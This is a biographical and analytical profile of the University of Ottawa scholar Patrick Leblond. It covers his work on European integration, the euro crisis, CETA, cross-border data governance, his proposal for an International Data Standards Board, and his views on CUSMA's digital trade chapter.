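# Patrick Leblond: his career and his work on European integration, data governance, digital trade and AI

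## Who is Patrick Leblond, and how did he come to his post in Ottawa?

Patrick Leblond is a Canadian scholar of international political economy, the study of how states, firms and international institutions shape trade, money and finance and are shaped by them. He is an associate professor in the University of Ottawa's Graduate School of Public and International Affairs and holds the university's CN-Paul M. Tellier Chair on Business and Public Policy. His earlier work is mostly about Europe: the euro, bank regulation, and the trade agreement between Canada and the European Union (CETA). Since 2017 he has also written about the rules for data that crosses borders.

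People who work on AI governance are most likely to come across Leblond's name through his writing on data. Developers train AI systems on large collections of data and sell their services in many countries, so rules about where data may go affect them directly. The terms "digital trade" and "data governance" come up throughout this work. Digital trade is trade in goods and services where the order, the delivery or some other part of the exchange happens digitally. In a 2017 post for the University of Ottawa's Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS), Leblond and his co-author Susan Ariel Aaronson gave the everyday examples of a website where the reader met a partner and a cloud service that stores the reader's photos. Data governance is the set of laws, standards and institutions that govern how people may collect, use and share data and move it across borders, including privacy laws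 and clauses on data in trade agreements.

### From auditing to political economy

Leblond studied business before politics. His fullest biography comes from CIRANO, a Montreal centre for research on organizations where he has been a fellow since 2008. He holds a B.B.A. from the business school HEC Montréal, an M.B.A. from Lund University in Sweden, an M.Phil. from Cambridge and a Ph.D. from Columbia. The Org, an aggregator of professional profiles and a weaker source, gives political science as the field of his doctorate. It also lists a degree from SOAS University of London that does not appear in his institutional biographies.

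Leblond is also a Chartered Professional Accountant. Before his academic career, he worked in accounting and auditing for Ernst & Young, and in corporate finance and strategy consulting for Arthur Andersen and for SECOR Consulting in Montreal. He treats this experience as part of his qualification for his current work. In *Leblond, Patrick*, an undated entry in the University of Ottawa's directory of experts, he attributes his expertise to his "training and experience in business, economics and international relations", and lists relations between business and government among his subjects, alongside international money and finance. His auditing work may also have influenced his later proposals for common data standards, since auditors check a company's books against standards that many companies share, but his biographies do not make this link.

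His first academic posts were in Montreal, where he taught international business at HEC Montréal and directed the Réseau économie internationale, a network on the international economy at CERIUM, the Université de Montréal's centre for international studies. By the mid-2000s, he was writing about European institutions. The earliest articles on his page in RePEc, a database of economics research, are one from 2004 on the European Union's move to monetary union and one from 2006 on its budget rules.

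Policy Options' *Patrick Leblond*, a contributor's profile in the magazine of the Institute for Research on Public Policy, describes him as an affiliated professor in the Department of International Business at HEC Montréal, his old school. He was once a visiting researcher at the institute, in Montreal, and held similar positions at the European University Institute in Florence and at Lund, where he had taken his M.B.A. He also taught as a visiting professor at the World Trade Institute in Bern and on a master of laws programme at the University of Barcelona. These two teaching posts are notable because Leblond is not a lawyer by training, and much of his later work concerns what particular clauses in trade agreements allow.

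### The Ottawa post and the Tellier Chair

Leblond went to Ottawa from HEC Montréal, probably by the autumn of 2011. His earliest post on the CIPS blog, about the euro crisis and the risk of a new recession, is dated 3 November 2011. He was still writing for the blog in July 2026.

The Graduate School of Public and International Affairs is part of the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Social Sciences. It covers the work of governments at home and abroad. In 2015 the school's home page featured Roland Paris on peacekeeping, David Zussman on how one Canadian government hands over to the next, and Scott Simon on Canada's role in the western Pacific. The school appoints senior fellows as well as professors. Leblond has several affiliations, but the university is his main one. RePEc weights his time at 90% for the University of Ottawa and 10% for CIRANO.

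His chair, on business and public policy, is named after the Canadian National Railway, or CN, and Paul Tellier, who led the railway after a career in the federal civil service. Tellier was born in Joliette, Quebec, in 1939 and earned a law degree at the University of Ottawa. According to the National Railroad Hall of Fame's *Paul M. Tellier*, he became deputy minister of Indian affairs in 1979, deputy minister of energy, mines and resources in 1982, and Clerk of the Privy Council, the highest post in the Canadian civil service, in 1985. In 1992 he moved to CN, where he was president and chief executive until 2002 and led the company through privatization. The Canadian Railway Hall of Fame's *The Paul M. Tellier Tunnel* (2018) credits him with the idea of the St. Clair Tunnel as a vital link in trade between Canada and the United States. The tunnel opened in 1995 between Sarnia, Ontario,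 and Port Huron, Michigan, and CN renamed it after him in 2004.

It is less clear who paid for the chair, though its name suggests CN. Tellier helped the university raise money as a member of the national cabinet of a campaign that had brought in more than $226 million by May 2007. *Exceeding Expectations* (2007), the University of Ottawa's summary of that campaign, gives some idea of what such posts cost. The investor Stephen Jarislowsky gave $1 million towards a chair in public sector management, and the retired lawyer Shirley Greenberg gave $3 million to endow one on women and the legal profession. The summary mentions neither CN nor the Tellier Chair, but it covers only selected gifts and the chair may have come later, so the omission is little help in establishing who paid.

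Leblond held the chair by August 2018, according to the author note to an article he wrote with Pascale Massot for the *Globe and Mail*. In *Harnessing Disruption*, Leblond and Massot (2018) argued that Canada should work with China to reform the World Trade Organization.

### The fellowship at CIGI

The same author note describes Leblond as a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. CIGI was founded in 2001 and describes itself as independent and non-partisan. It supports research, builds networks of specialists and develops proposals to improve how countries manage shared problems together.

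Leblond has written short policy papers for readers in and around government. *Leblond, Patrick*, his entry in EUCAnet's Canadian directory of specialists on the European Union, lists two CIGI papers from 2016, both on CETA. The first, an eight-page paper from February, covers what the agreement would mean for financial services. In the second, a thirteen-page paper from October, he argues that the agreement would reach its full potential only if the parties implemented it completely. He was therefore writing for CIGI by early 2016, though he may not yet have been a fellow, since think tanks also publish outside authors.

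It is less certain that he is still a senior fellow. The author note in a policy brief he published in 2025 does not mention the fellowship. The website Statecraft lists him as a senior fellow on a page that includes his recent articles about Prime Minister Mark Carney, who took office in March 2025. But its biography matches, almost word for word, the undated one in the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Patrick Leblond*, so it seems to be a standard paragraph that organizations reuse, and it may be out of date. He may well still hold the fellowship, but it is only safe to say that he held it in 2018.

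### A public commentator

Leblond publishes articles in academic journals, including the *Journal of European Public Policy* and the *Journal of International Economic Law*. He also comments on current events in English and French, for newspapers and broadcasters and on the CIPS blog. CIPS lists more than two dozen of his posts, over half of them from 2015 to 2017, when Greece voted on its bailout terms, Britain voted to leave the European Union and the Trump administration reopened the North American Free Trade Agreement. The posts are brief and usually urge a government to do something, so readers who want the evidence behind a recommendation will often need to go to his longer work.

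In EUCAnet's *Patrick Leblond*, a media guide for scholars of the European Union, Leblond gives two reasons for talking to journalists. The public should understand what is going on in the world and what it means for everyday life, and an academic can add nuance, because "nothing is ever black and white". He advises colleagues to keep answers short, give a concrete example and turn down interviews on subjects outside their expertise. He used to prepare for hours for a single radio or television appearance, but came to think it a waste of time, since a specialist ought to be able to talk about a topic for five minutes. He also says that Canadian media always ask what an issue means for Canada. Many of his own posts take up the same question, including those on a Pacific trade pact and Chinese investment in mining.

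Leblond's work has widened geographically over the years. The University of Ottawa lists his regions as Europe and North America, with an interest in China's effect on the world economy. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics for general readers, describes his focus as Canada, North America, Europe and "increasingly, China". He started with Europe, and explained his interest in it in a video interview, *The EU, a Fascinating Topic to Study and Learn from*, when the European Union had 28 members. He credited integrating so many countries' economic, social and political life with making the continent stable and peaceful. He also valued the EU as one of the main promoters of global governance, at a time when he was less sure of the United States, China and Russia.

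## What did he study before he turned to data?

Before 2017, Leblond mostly studied what happens when European states share rules, a currency or a market. In each study he examined a single case, and in most he asked who ends up in control. His background in auditing shows most clearly in his work on accounting standards, which began with a conference paper in 2005.

### Accounting standards

Since January 2005, companies listed on EU stock exchanges have had to prepare their consolidated accounts under standards written by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body. In *The International dimension of the harmonization of accounting standards in the EU*, Leblond (2005) asked why the EU harmonized accounting then, and why it chose the IASB's standards over American, British or European ones. He explained the timing with neofunctionalism, a theory in which integration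 in one area creates pressure for integration in the next. As Europe's capital markets merged, investors needed accounts they could compare. He attributed the choice of standards to national governments, but argued that global capital markets had shaped what those governments wanted. Continental governments hoped to make their own capital markets competitive again.

In a later article, Leblond (2011) looked at how much influence the EU had over the standards after it delegated the job of setting them to the IASB. He used the principal-agent framework, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent that may have its own aims. He found that neither the EU nor the United States had much influence over the content of the standards between 2002 and 2010, because the IASB kept a delicate balance between the two. The EU was the IASB's most important user and the United States was the market it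 still hoped to win, so a large concession to either might have driven the other away.

The financial crisis is a problem for this account. Under fair-value rules, banks record many assets at current market prices, so their reported losses grow when markets fall. According to Compliance Week's *IASB chief nearly quit on fair value pressure*, European Commission officials pressed the IASB so hard to relax these rules that its chairman, David Tweedie, considered resigning. The board did make major changes. According to CEPR's *IFRS stress test*, the EU forced it to revise its rules on classifying assets in October 2008. Bengtsson (2011), in *Repoliticalization of accounting standard setting*, found that power over the standards had shifted towards political interests.

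Bengtsson was not replying to Leblond, and their findings can be partly reconciled, since Leblond was describing nine years of standards and Bengtsson was describing the effect of one crisis. Still, "not much influence" seems too strong for 2008, although the EU does not seem to have turned that success into lasting control. In *Accounting standards* (2020), the French think tank Terra Nova was still urging Europe to take back sovereign powers over how the standards are made.

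### The euro crisis and banking union

The next crisis put the euro itself in doubt. In *One for All and All for One*, Leblond (2011) recalled that people saw the eurozone as a safe haven when the global financial crisis first reached Europe, but that the talk changed completely after the first Greek bailout in May 2010. In a 2015 article, Leblond and Michele Chang of the College of Europe tried to explain why bond investors had changed their minds about eurozone governments. Investors had charged these governments similar interest rates before the crisis, suddenly demanded much more from the weaker ones in 2010, and gradually accepted lower rates again from mid-2011, at different times for different countries.

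Bad public finances explain some of this. Greece's 2009 deficit was 15.7% of GDP after repeated revisions. But Chang and Leblond argued that investors' confidence depended largely on whether they expected other eurozone members to support a country in trouble. Without that expectation, fear of a default could be self-fulfilling, because worried investors charge more for loans, which makes a default more likely. This would explain why large joint rescues did more to end the crisis than spending cuts by the debtor countries alone. Two cases from 2013 support the argument. Bond investors showed little concern about Greece or Slovenia that year, although Greece's deficit was much higher than the year before and Slovenia's was also large.

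The theory fits Ireland and Portugal less well. Their borrowing costs kept rising after their bailouts in November 2010 and May 2011, even though EU governments had already announced a €750 billion rescue plan. Chang and Leblond could answer that investors did not yet believe in the commitment, but they could say the same of any rescue that fails, which makes the theory hard to test. The European Central Bank (ECB) was also buying government bonds from May 2010, so it is difficult to separate investors' trust in other governments from their trust in the central bank.

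Leblond later misjudged Greece's referendum of July 2015. In an article that month, which CIPS republished, he presented it as a vote on whether to stay in the euro area and warned that a no would waste five years of austerity. Greeks rejected their creditors' terms, but their government then accepted a new bailout and the country kept the euro.

The crisis also led the EU to create a banking union, which moves bank supervision and decisions about failing banks from national to European authorities. A shared currency might need this because banks hold a lot of their own government's debt and governments bail out banks. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, describes how this mutual dependence leads to weak supervision in normal times and to a vicious circle in a crisis, when a government's troubles damage its banks and the banks' troubles damage the government. Eurozone members have given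 up the power to break this circle by having their own central banks lend freely.

Howarth and Quaglia (2015), in *The Political Economy of the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, framed this problem as an "inconsistent quartet". They argued that euro members could not combine financial stability, financial integration and the single currency with national financial policies, so a member that wanted the first three had to accept common policies. Leblond (2014), in *The logic of a banking union for Europe*, argued more cautiously that the euro might survive and function without a banking union, but that financial integration would cost more and all the pressure to keep the system stable would fall on the ECB.

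Events since then are consistent with Leblond's version, although they do not rule out the other. By September 2014, the EU had agreed on ECB supervision of most of the banking sector and on a common board and fund for closing failed banks. In *Europe's half a banking union* (2014), Bruegel considered this arrangement worthwhile despite its gaps. Ten years later, Bruegel judged that common supervision had removed an important part of the ties between banks and states. But crisis management was still mostly national, banks still held too much of their home country's debt, and cross-border integration was poor. The euro has therefore lasted for years with an incomplete banking union and roughly the kind of problems Leblond described, though nobody knows how it would have done without any banking union.

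Leblond also edited a 2015 special issue of the *Journal of European Public Policy* with Demosthenes Ioannou and Arne Niemann, on how theories of European integration apply in times of crisis.

### Why Danes and Swedes kept their crowns

The euro also needed the confidence of voters. Denmark rejected it in a referendum in September 2000, with 53.1% against, and so did Sweden in September 2003, with 56.1% against. Among Danes who had made up their minds, support for joining had fallen from almost 60% in January 1999 to less than half by June 2000. Most researchers nevertheless explained the two results by things that change slowly, such as concern for sovereignty or distrust of politicians.

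In *Is My Crown Better than Your Euro?* (2007), Leblond and Sara Hobolt, then a political scientist at Oxford, suggested that exchange rates were part of the reason. They argued that people treat a currency as a national symbol and its exchange rate as a sign of its worth. They therefore predicted that people would be less willing to give up a strong national currency and less willing to accept a weak replacement.

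To test this, they used monthly polls from January 1999 onwards, with 57 months of data for Denmark and 56 for Sweden. They used a regression to predict the share of voters in favour of joining the euro from the previous month's share and exchange rates, controlling for consumer confidence, unemployment and support for the governing parties. In Sweden, whose krona floated freely, support for the euro was 9 percentage points higher when a euro cost one krona more. Denmark kept its krone almost fixed against the euro, so the krone-euro rate could explain very little. Support there was instead linked to the euro's value in dollars, and was 1.37 percentage points higher when the euro was worth 10 US cents more.

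The euro lost about 30 cents between its launch and the Danish referendum. On their estimate, that would have cost the yes side about four points, more than the roughly three points by which it fell short of a majority. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so it does not prove that the exchange rate decided the vote, but Henrik Dam Kristensen, the Danish government's campaign director, thought it had. He told Hobolt that the euro was "in free fall" and that the campaign had found it impossible to explain the connection.

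The Swedish results contained a surprise. Support for joining rose when the euro was weaker against the dollar, the opposite of the second prediction. Hobolt and Leblond put this down to arithmetic:

kronor per euro = kronor per dollar × dollars per euro

If the price of a euro in kronor stays the same while the euro falls against the dollar, the krona must be falling against the dollar too. Swedes may simply have been reacting to a weak krona. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves Denmark as the only direct support for the second prediction. Even there, the krone was falling against the dollar along with the euro, which by the first prediction should have made Danes keener to replace it. Hobolt and Leblond pointed out that Danish newspapers rarely mentioned the krone's fall, while the euro's fall was front-page news. If so, voters responded to the exchange rate as the press presented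 it.

Their results also differed from earlier research. Joseph Jupille and David Leblang had found that economic calculation played no significant role in the Danish vote. Hobolt and Leblond replied that this was to be expected, since Denmark already tied its krone to the euro and joining would have changed little in practice. The euro's weakness could still matter as a symbol. Claes de Vreese and Holli Semetko had found that Danes who disapproved of their government were more likely to vote no. Hobolt and Leblond found no such link in Denmark's monthly totals, but both findings can be true, because the earlier study compared individuals and theirs compared months.

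Hobolt and Leblond (2009) kept both main conclusions in the published article. These probably apply best to countries still deciding whether to join, because people who already use the euro have no stronger national currency to hold on to. Inside the euro area, most citizens in nearly every member state supported the currency from 1999 to 2017, according to Ideas on Europe's *Economic Recovery Strengthens Public Support for the Euro*, although its value against the dollar rose and fell a great deal. Banque de France (2025) put support at 83% of Europeans.

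### CETA and the limits of a signature

Leblond's work on CETA is more practical, and much of it deals with who could stop the agreement. Canada's federal government can sign a treaty, but it cannot make the provinces change their laws in areas the constitution leaves to them. In a November 2012 post for CIPS, Leblond and his Ottawa colleague Patrick Fafard argued that Quebec had no veto over the agreement, and in 2013 they published a journal article on the provinces' role in the last stage of the talks. In January 2015, after Newfoundland suspended its participation in trade agreements, Leblond asked whether the province was putting CETA at risk, but no province ultimately stopped the agreement.

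The more serious threat to CETA came from Europe. In slides for a September 2016 webinar, Leblond (2016) explained that the EU could have treated CETA as an agreement for the EU alone, which would have needed only a qualified majority of governments and a majority in the European Parliament. For what he called political reasons, the EU instead treated it as a "mixed" agreement, which meant that every government had to agree and the member states' parliaments would vote as well. He listed Bulgaria and Romania as countries that might veto it, and Austria, Belgium and Germany as places where a parliament might vote no.

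Belgium did become the problem, but earlier than his list implied, when the region of Wallonia held up the signing of CETA in October 2016. On 24 October, CIPS published a post by Leblond titled "End of CETA, End of European Trade Deals". The two sides signed the agreement six days later. The title was wrong if he meant it as a forecast, but he may have meant it as a warning about what would happen if Wallonia refused.

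His other expectations were more accurate. In June 2015 he had said that a delay in the European Parliament over TTIP, a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the United States, would not affect CETA. CETA went ahead while TTIP stalled. He also expected about 95% of CETA to apply provisionally, before the national parliaments ratified it. The main exceptions would be investor protection, including the system that lets foreign investors bring claims against governments, and parts of the chapter on financial services. The Canada Gazette's *Canada-European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2017) confirmed that most of the agreement would apply from 21 September 2017.

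Leblond thought implementing CETA would be harder than signing it. His October 2016 paper for CIGI, *Making the Most of CETA*, dealt with the main problems of implementation and with how institutions should coordinate the work. In *Signing CETA is just the beginning* (2016), he called for close cooperation to keep the agreement "a living one" that could adapt as the two economies changed. He also saw a reason to hurry, noting in *A Transatlantic Perspective on CETA* that Canadian firms would have better access to Europe than American firms only until the EU and the United States reached their own deal.

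But implementation can only deliver what CETA's text allows. Magntorn and Winters (2018), in *Briefing Paper 18*, found that the agreement opened some EU service sectors almost completely but left financial services, the subject of Leblond's other 2016 CIGI paper, "very restricted".

CETA was still not fully ratified in March 2024, when the French Senate voted against ratification. Leblond and Geneviève Dufour, a law professor at Ottawa, responded with a post for CIPS subtitled "No Need to Panic!". They were right about the immediate effect, since the vote did not end CETA's provisional application. But the vote came more than six years after most of CETA had taken effect, which showed how long a mixed agreement can remain open to challenge.

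Throughout this work, Leblond examines who writes common rules and what states give up by adopting them. The EU gave up direct control over accounting standards but could still put pressure on the IASB in a crisis. Euro members gave up their own currencies and, later, much of their bank supervision, while Danish and Swedish voters rejected adopting the euro. With CETA, governments agreed on the rules and then had to win over regions and parliaments. Leblond later used the bodies that set financial standards as a model for governing data across borders.

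## What is his argument about data that crosses borders?

Between 2018 and 2021, Leblond argued that countries that want data to cross their borders freely need common rules for protecting it, and that trade agreements are the wrong place to write those rules. He developed the first parts of the argument with Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University who specializes in digital trade.

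### Three data realms

In *Another Digital Divide*, Aaronson and Leblond (2018) argued that the United States, the EU and China were using domestic and foreign policy to gain the advantages of having more data and more kinds of it. The three had in effect created separate "data realms", each with its own approach to data governance, and other countries had become "rule takers".

Leblond described the realms more fully in the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series* (2020), a webinar for Canadian officials. He placed the United States at one end of a spectrum because it favours free data flows and pursues them through trade agreements. He placed China, which relies on independent national regulation, at the other end, and the EU, with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in between. China tries to bring other countries into its realm through its "Digital Silk Road",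 while the EU does so by requiring them to meet its privacy standard before personal data can move to them freely. Canada trades heavily with both the United States and the EU, so it has to stay compatible with both sets of rules.

Aaronson and Leblond thought the realms could make it harder for the World Trade Organization (WTO) to govern trade in data, but could also push the three powers to use the WTO to find common ground. So far the first prediction looks more accurate. A group of WTO members began working towards an agreement on electronic commerce in December 2017, but in a 2019 submission China called for more exploratory discussions before members negotiated on data flows. *The Digital Trade Data Heist* (Rangel, Vipra and Wallach, 2026) reports that the United States withdrew its proposals on data flows in 2023, and that the text negotiators announced in 2024 contained no obligations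 on data flows.

### The data trilemma

In a September 2019 CIGI paper, Leblond and Aaronson examined what a rule taker can do. They summarized the problem in *A Plurilateral "Single Data Area" Is the Solution to Canada's Data Trilemma* (2020). Canada's population is too small to generate all the high-quality data that a data-driven economy needs, so data has to cross its borders. But people, firms and governments will take part in that economy only if they trust it. According to the data trilemma, a country can have only two of three things: free cross-border data flows, a high-trust data environment and its own national data protection regime.

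Suppose a Canadian company wants to send customers' health records to a firm abroad for processing. If Canada has its own strict law and wants customers to trust that their data is safe, it may have to block transfers to countries with weaker protection, so data no longer flows freely. If Canada keeps its own law but lets the records go anywhere, customers cannot know what will happen to their data abroad, so they have less trust. If Canada wants both free flows and trust, the other country has to protect the records equally well. Canada must then adopt that country's standards or agree on common ones, so its rules are no longer purely national.

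Leblond took the idea from finance. The economist Dirk Schoenmaker had argued that countries cannot have financial stability, financial integration and national financial policies all at once. His argument is a simpler version of Howarth and Quaglia's "inconsistent quartet".

The hardest case for the data trilemma is GDPR adequacy, the EU's finding that another country protects personal data well enough to receive it without extra safeguards. As of 2025, the EU had made such findings for Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others, and for commercial organizations in Canada. These countries have their own privacy laws. The conference slides *How Does Privacy Facilitate Trade* say that Canada's finding was renewed in January 2024 and warn companies that the finding does not make them compliant with the GDPR. Canada therefore seems to have all three elements of the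 trilemma at once, at least in its dealings with Europe.

In the 2020 webinar, Leblond answered that "in a way, we are being forced to use their standards". There is good evidence for this. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the European Commission monitors the countries it has approved and can amend or revoke its approval. The EU's top court has also struck down earlier approvals for the United States. In *Toward a Balanced and Inclusive Canada-EU Digital Trade Agreement*, Leblond and Camilleri (2025) called the future of Canada's status uncertain because Ottawa had repeatedly failed to modernize its privacy law.

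But adequacy requires equivalent protection, which countries can achieve with different laws. Companies can also send data to countries without an adequacy finding, and many use standard contracts that the EU has approved. Whether the trilemma is strictly true then depends on what counts as a country's own regime. Adequacy is a counterexample if the term only means a law that differs from other countries' laws. But if it means complete freedom to set the level of protection, the trilemma is true almost by definition, since no country can promise its partners a minimum and also keep the right to go below it. Leblond also conceded in the webinar that trust was probably the "least well defined" of the three, which makes it hard to tell when a country has lost it.

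The trilemma is therefore better understood as a trade-off in which a country is likely to lose more in data flows or trust the further its rules are from its partners'. It is still useful in this weaker form, and Leblond was still applying it in March 2026, according to The Wire Report's *Canada-EU digital trade deal could set global standard for data, privacy regulations* (2026).

### A single data area

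Leblond and Aaronson proposed that Canada give up the purely national regime and form a single data area with the EU, Japan and the United States, in which personal and non-personal data would move freely under common standards. An International Data Standards Board would write the standards and check that members enforced them. If a member fell short, the others could restrict data flows to it until it fixed the problem. Any other country willing to adopt and enforce the standards could join, with financial and technical help.

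Leblond later allowed for "common (or equivalent)" standards, which makes the proposal more realistic but also closer to adequacy. The main difference is that members would write the standard together, whereas the EU alone decides what counts as adequate.

Two of the other speakers at the 2020 webinar gave reasons to doubt that countries could agree. Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University, thought governments understood data too poorly to set common rules, and wanted each country to experiment first and sign up only to a bare minimum. Aaronson saw no international consensus on data. Leblond was more hopeful, pointing to surveys in which people in many countries, including China, said they cared about privacy, though people who care about privacy may still disagree about what the law should require.

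### What the trade agreements allow

Leblond also had to show why existing trade agreements were inadequate. Geist (2018), in *Data Rules in Modern Trade Agreements*, had warned that Canada might already have signed away much of its freedom to regulate where companies store data and when they may transfer it. In 2021, Leblond examined this problem in the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which includes Canada but not the United States, and the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA). Both agreements restrict data localization, meaning legal requirements to store or process data inside a country.

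| | CPTPP | CUSMA |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on sending data abroad | Banned by Article 14.11, with a public policy exception | Banned by Article 19.11, with a public policy exception |
| Data localization | Banned by Article 14.13, with a public policy exception | Banned by Article 19.12, with no public policy exception |
| Government procurement and data held for a government | Outside both bans | Outside both bans |

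Suppose Canada passed a law requiring companies to get customers' explicit consent before sending their personal data abroad, as the federal privacy commissioner proposed in 2019, and to keep health records on servers in Canada.

Under the CPTPP, Canada would have to show that the consent rule served a "legitimate public policy objective", was not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and restricted transfers no more than the objective required. Privacy is a plausible objective, and the rule would apply to Canadian and foreign companies alike. The last condition is harder to meet because Canada's existing privacy law already holds companies responsible for data they pass to others, so a challenger could argue that consent is unnecessary. The storage rule would face the same tests, but Canada's case would be weaker because it would have to explain why safeguards such as encryption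 were not enough. Leblond cited a legal scholar who doubted that data localization could pass these tests.

CUSMA is stricter on both transfers and storage. Its exception for transfers resembles the CPTPP's, but a footnote excludes measures that treat transfers differently solely because they cross a border, if this puts the other members' suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. A consent rule that applies only to transfers abroad comes close to that description. The storage rule would breach Article 19.12 outright if it covered records that private companies hold for their own business.

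Leblond wrote that the only possible exception to CUSMA's ban on data localization requirements was for data connected with government. This is overstated, because CUSMA's general exceptions, in Article 32.1, also apply to its digital chapter and include measures necessary to enforce privacy laws. A separate article provides an exception for essential security. Canada would therefore have a defence if it required data localization, though a narrower one than under the CPTPP.

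The exemption for government data protects some existing Canadian policy. *Data Is Dangerous* (Aaronson, 2020) describes 2018 federal rules on where to store various types of data. Foreign cloud companies can meet these rules by keeping the data in Canada. The government worried that foreign laws could force the disclosure of sensitive data without its knowledge. Leblond was less sure that the CPTPP exemption covered data held for provinces and cities, because the agreement defines a "Party" as a state or separate customs territory.

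In both agreements, a small dispute panel would have to decide what is legitimate and necessary, with no agreed international standards to guide it. Leblond drew two different but compatible warnings from this. In his study of Canada, he worried that panels would stop governments from protecting their citizens. In his chapter for Borchert and Winters's *Addressing Impediments to Digital Trade* (2021), he thought it more likely that governments would restrict data as they pleased, because nobody would want to bring a case and risk a bad precedent.

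He had some precedent for expecting few cases. It took about seven decades for a panel to rule on the national security exception in the main agreement on trade in goods, and only one WTO dispute had involved the exception for financial regulation. Leblond also expected little from a WTO agreement on electronic commerce, because he thought China would not accept anything much stronger than the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China. RCEP lets each government judge for itself whether a restriction is necessary and keeps such disputes away from panels.

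### Learning from financial regulators

Trade in financial services has a similar problem. Agreements let governments take "prudential" measures to protect depositors and keep the financial system stable, but the WTO's services agreement does not define the word. Finance does have international standards, however, and some agreements, including CETA, refer to them in their rules on whether a measure is reasonable. Leblond wanted to create equivalent standards for data.

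Robert Fay of CIGI had already suggested a "digital stability board" on the model of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20. Leblond thought this was the wrong model, because that board mainly coordinates other bodies and reports to political leaders. He preferred the standard-setting bodies themselves and looked at three:

- The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, founded in 1974, brings together central bankers and bank supervisors. It decides by consensus, had a secretariat of only 17 people and cannot make law.
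- The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), founded in 1983, brings together market regulators from 130 jurisdictions. It can suspend or expel members.
- The IASB, which Leblond had studied earlier, publishes draft standards for comment before it adopts them.

National regulators usually adopt these standards voluntarily, because they want to keep their standing among their peers and because investors may avoid a country that ignores the rules. IOSCO has also used stronger pressure. In 2002 it created an information-sharing agreement for regulators and admitted only those whose national laws allowed them to cooperate. It later put members that had not applied on a watch list, offered them help with changing their laws, and eventually took away their votes and committee seats. This is Leblond's best precedent, because it led countries to change their legislation.

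His International Data Standards Board would combine features of all three bodies. National data protection authorities would run it, with one vote each. An executive committee would write standards on matters such as consent, storage and disposal, after consulting businesses, workers and consumers. Seats on the committee would depend on the size of members' digital economies, with some geographical balance. The board would publish assessments of each country and could warn, suspend or expel members.

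The procedures would probably transfer well to data, but the conditions that made them work in finance might not exist there. Financial standard-setters could rely on established national regulators, whereas some countries would have to create a data protection authority before they could join. Bank supervisors also share a fairly clear goal, financial stability, while data rules have to balance privacy, security, competition and free expression. The EU also treats privacy as a human right. Girard (2022), who proposed a Data Standards Task Force for a "single data zone", attributed the stalemate over global data standards partly to rivalry between the United States and China.

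A country that ignores a Basel standard may lose its reputation, but a country expelled from the single data area could also lose access to data its companies depend on. So governments would probably want to control the board's decisions themselves, and the board could lose the independence that Leblond admired in the financial bodies. Even the IASB came under heavy political pressure in 2008.

The board would not replace existing trade agreements either. If the board suspended the United States, and Canada then cut off data flows, the United States could challenge Canada under CUSMA. The board's standards might help Canada's defence, but a panel would not have to follow them. Leblond noted that a WTO panel had declined to use international standards to judge Argentina's financial rules.

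### Do the trade rules go too far?

Diego Marroquín Bitar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defends CUSMA's digital chapter in *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* (2026), written for that year's review of the agreement. He argues that the chapter's ban on data localization let Canadian and Mexican firms use cloud services across the region without building costly data centres at home, and gave American firms one legal framework for three markets. He adds that no country can build all its own digital technology and stay competitive, since even chips designed in the United States depend on factories in Taiwan and machinery from Europe.

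Marroquín Bitar puts North America's cross-border digital trade at more than $250 billion a year. This figure indicates how much trade could be affected, but doesn't measure how much exists because of CUSMA. He also cites the economist Dan Ciuriak's estimate that counting the value of data would add $800–900 billion to annual American exports. Marroquín Bitar uses the estimate to argue that Washington should protect the chapter, but it could equally lead Canadians to wonder who gains most from free data flows.

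Rangel and colleagues, writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, think the rules are far too restrictive. They compare CUSMA with a Mercosur agreement in South America and one between the EU and New Zealand. All three ban data localization, but CUSMA has the broadest ban on restricting transfers and the weakest exceptions. CUSMA protects transfers from a member country to anywhere in the world, while the EU-New Zealand rules cover only data moving between the two parties and leave them much freer to protect privacy.

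They also point out that governments using the WTO exceptions on which CUSMA's is based have failed in 46 of 48 attempts. This record suggests that Canada should not count on CUSMA's exception to protect a privacy law if a case were brought. An ordinary privacy law may have a better than 4% chance of surviving, though, because governments choose which measures to challenge and probably pick the weaker ones.

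The EU-New Zealand agreement shows that negotiators can reduce the uncertainty that worried Leblond without creating a new international body. The trade-off, as he described, is that either side can restrict personal data more easily. His own proposal avoids this drawback only if the members can agree on common standards, and the United States now looks unlikely to be a founder. Rangel and colleagues note that it has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries it considers adversaries, and that its recent agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia require only those countries to let data flow freely. By 2025, Leblond was proposing to start with the EU.

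## What has he urged since 2022, and what does he say about AI?

In 2022, three years before he proposed starting with Europe, Leblond argued that Canada, Mexico and the United States should use CUSMA's digital chapter as the basis for joining up their digital markets. He made the case in *The USMCA and digital trade in North America*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and called the chapter the most advanced of its kind in any free trade agreement.

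This position is surprising because Leblond had warned that the same chapter left Canada little room to protect data. The two views are partly compatible. He still doubted that the chapter would keep data moving, because its provisions might not stop national, provincial or state governments from creating new obstacles. He valued it as a starting point because it also commits the three countries to cooperate, and he wanted them to use that cooperation to write common privacy standards. But his emphasis had changed. The Brookings essay is mostly about the risk that separate privacy laws would block trade.

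### A council for North America

CUSMA provides for a forum on digital trade. Leblond wanted a permanent North American Digital Trade Council, with a responsible minister in each country, its own staff and budget, and regular contact with provinces, states and businesses. It would work on rural internet access, cheaper cross-border payments, data protection and rules for online platforms. He acknowledged in a footnote that a forum does not guarantee success, citing the failed North American Competitiveness Council.

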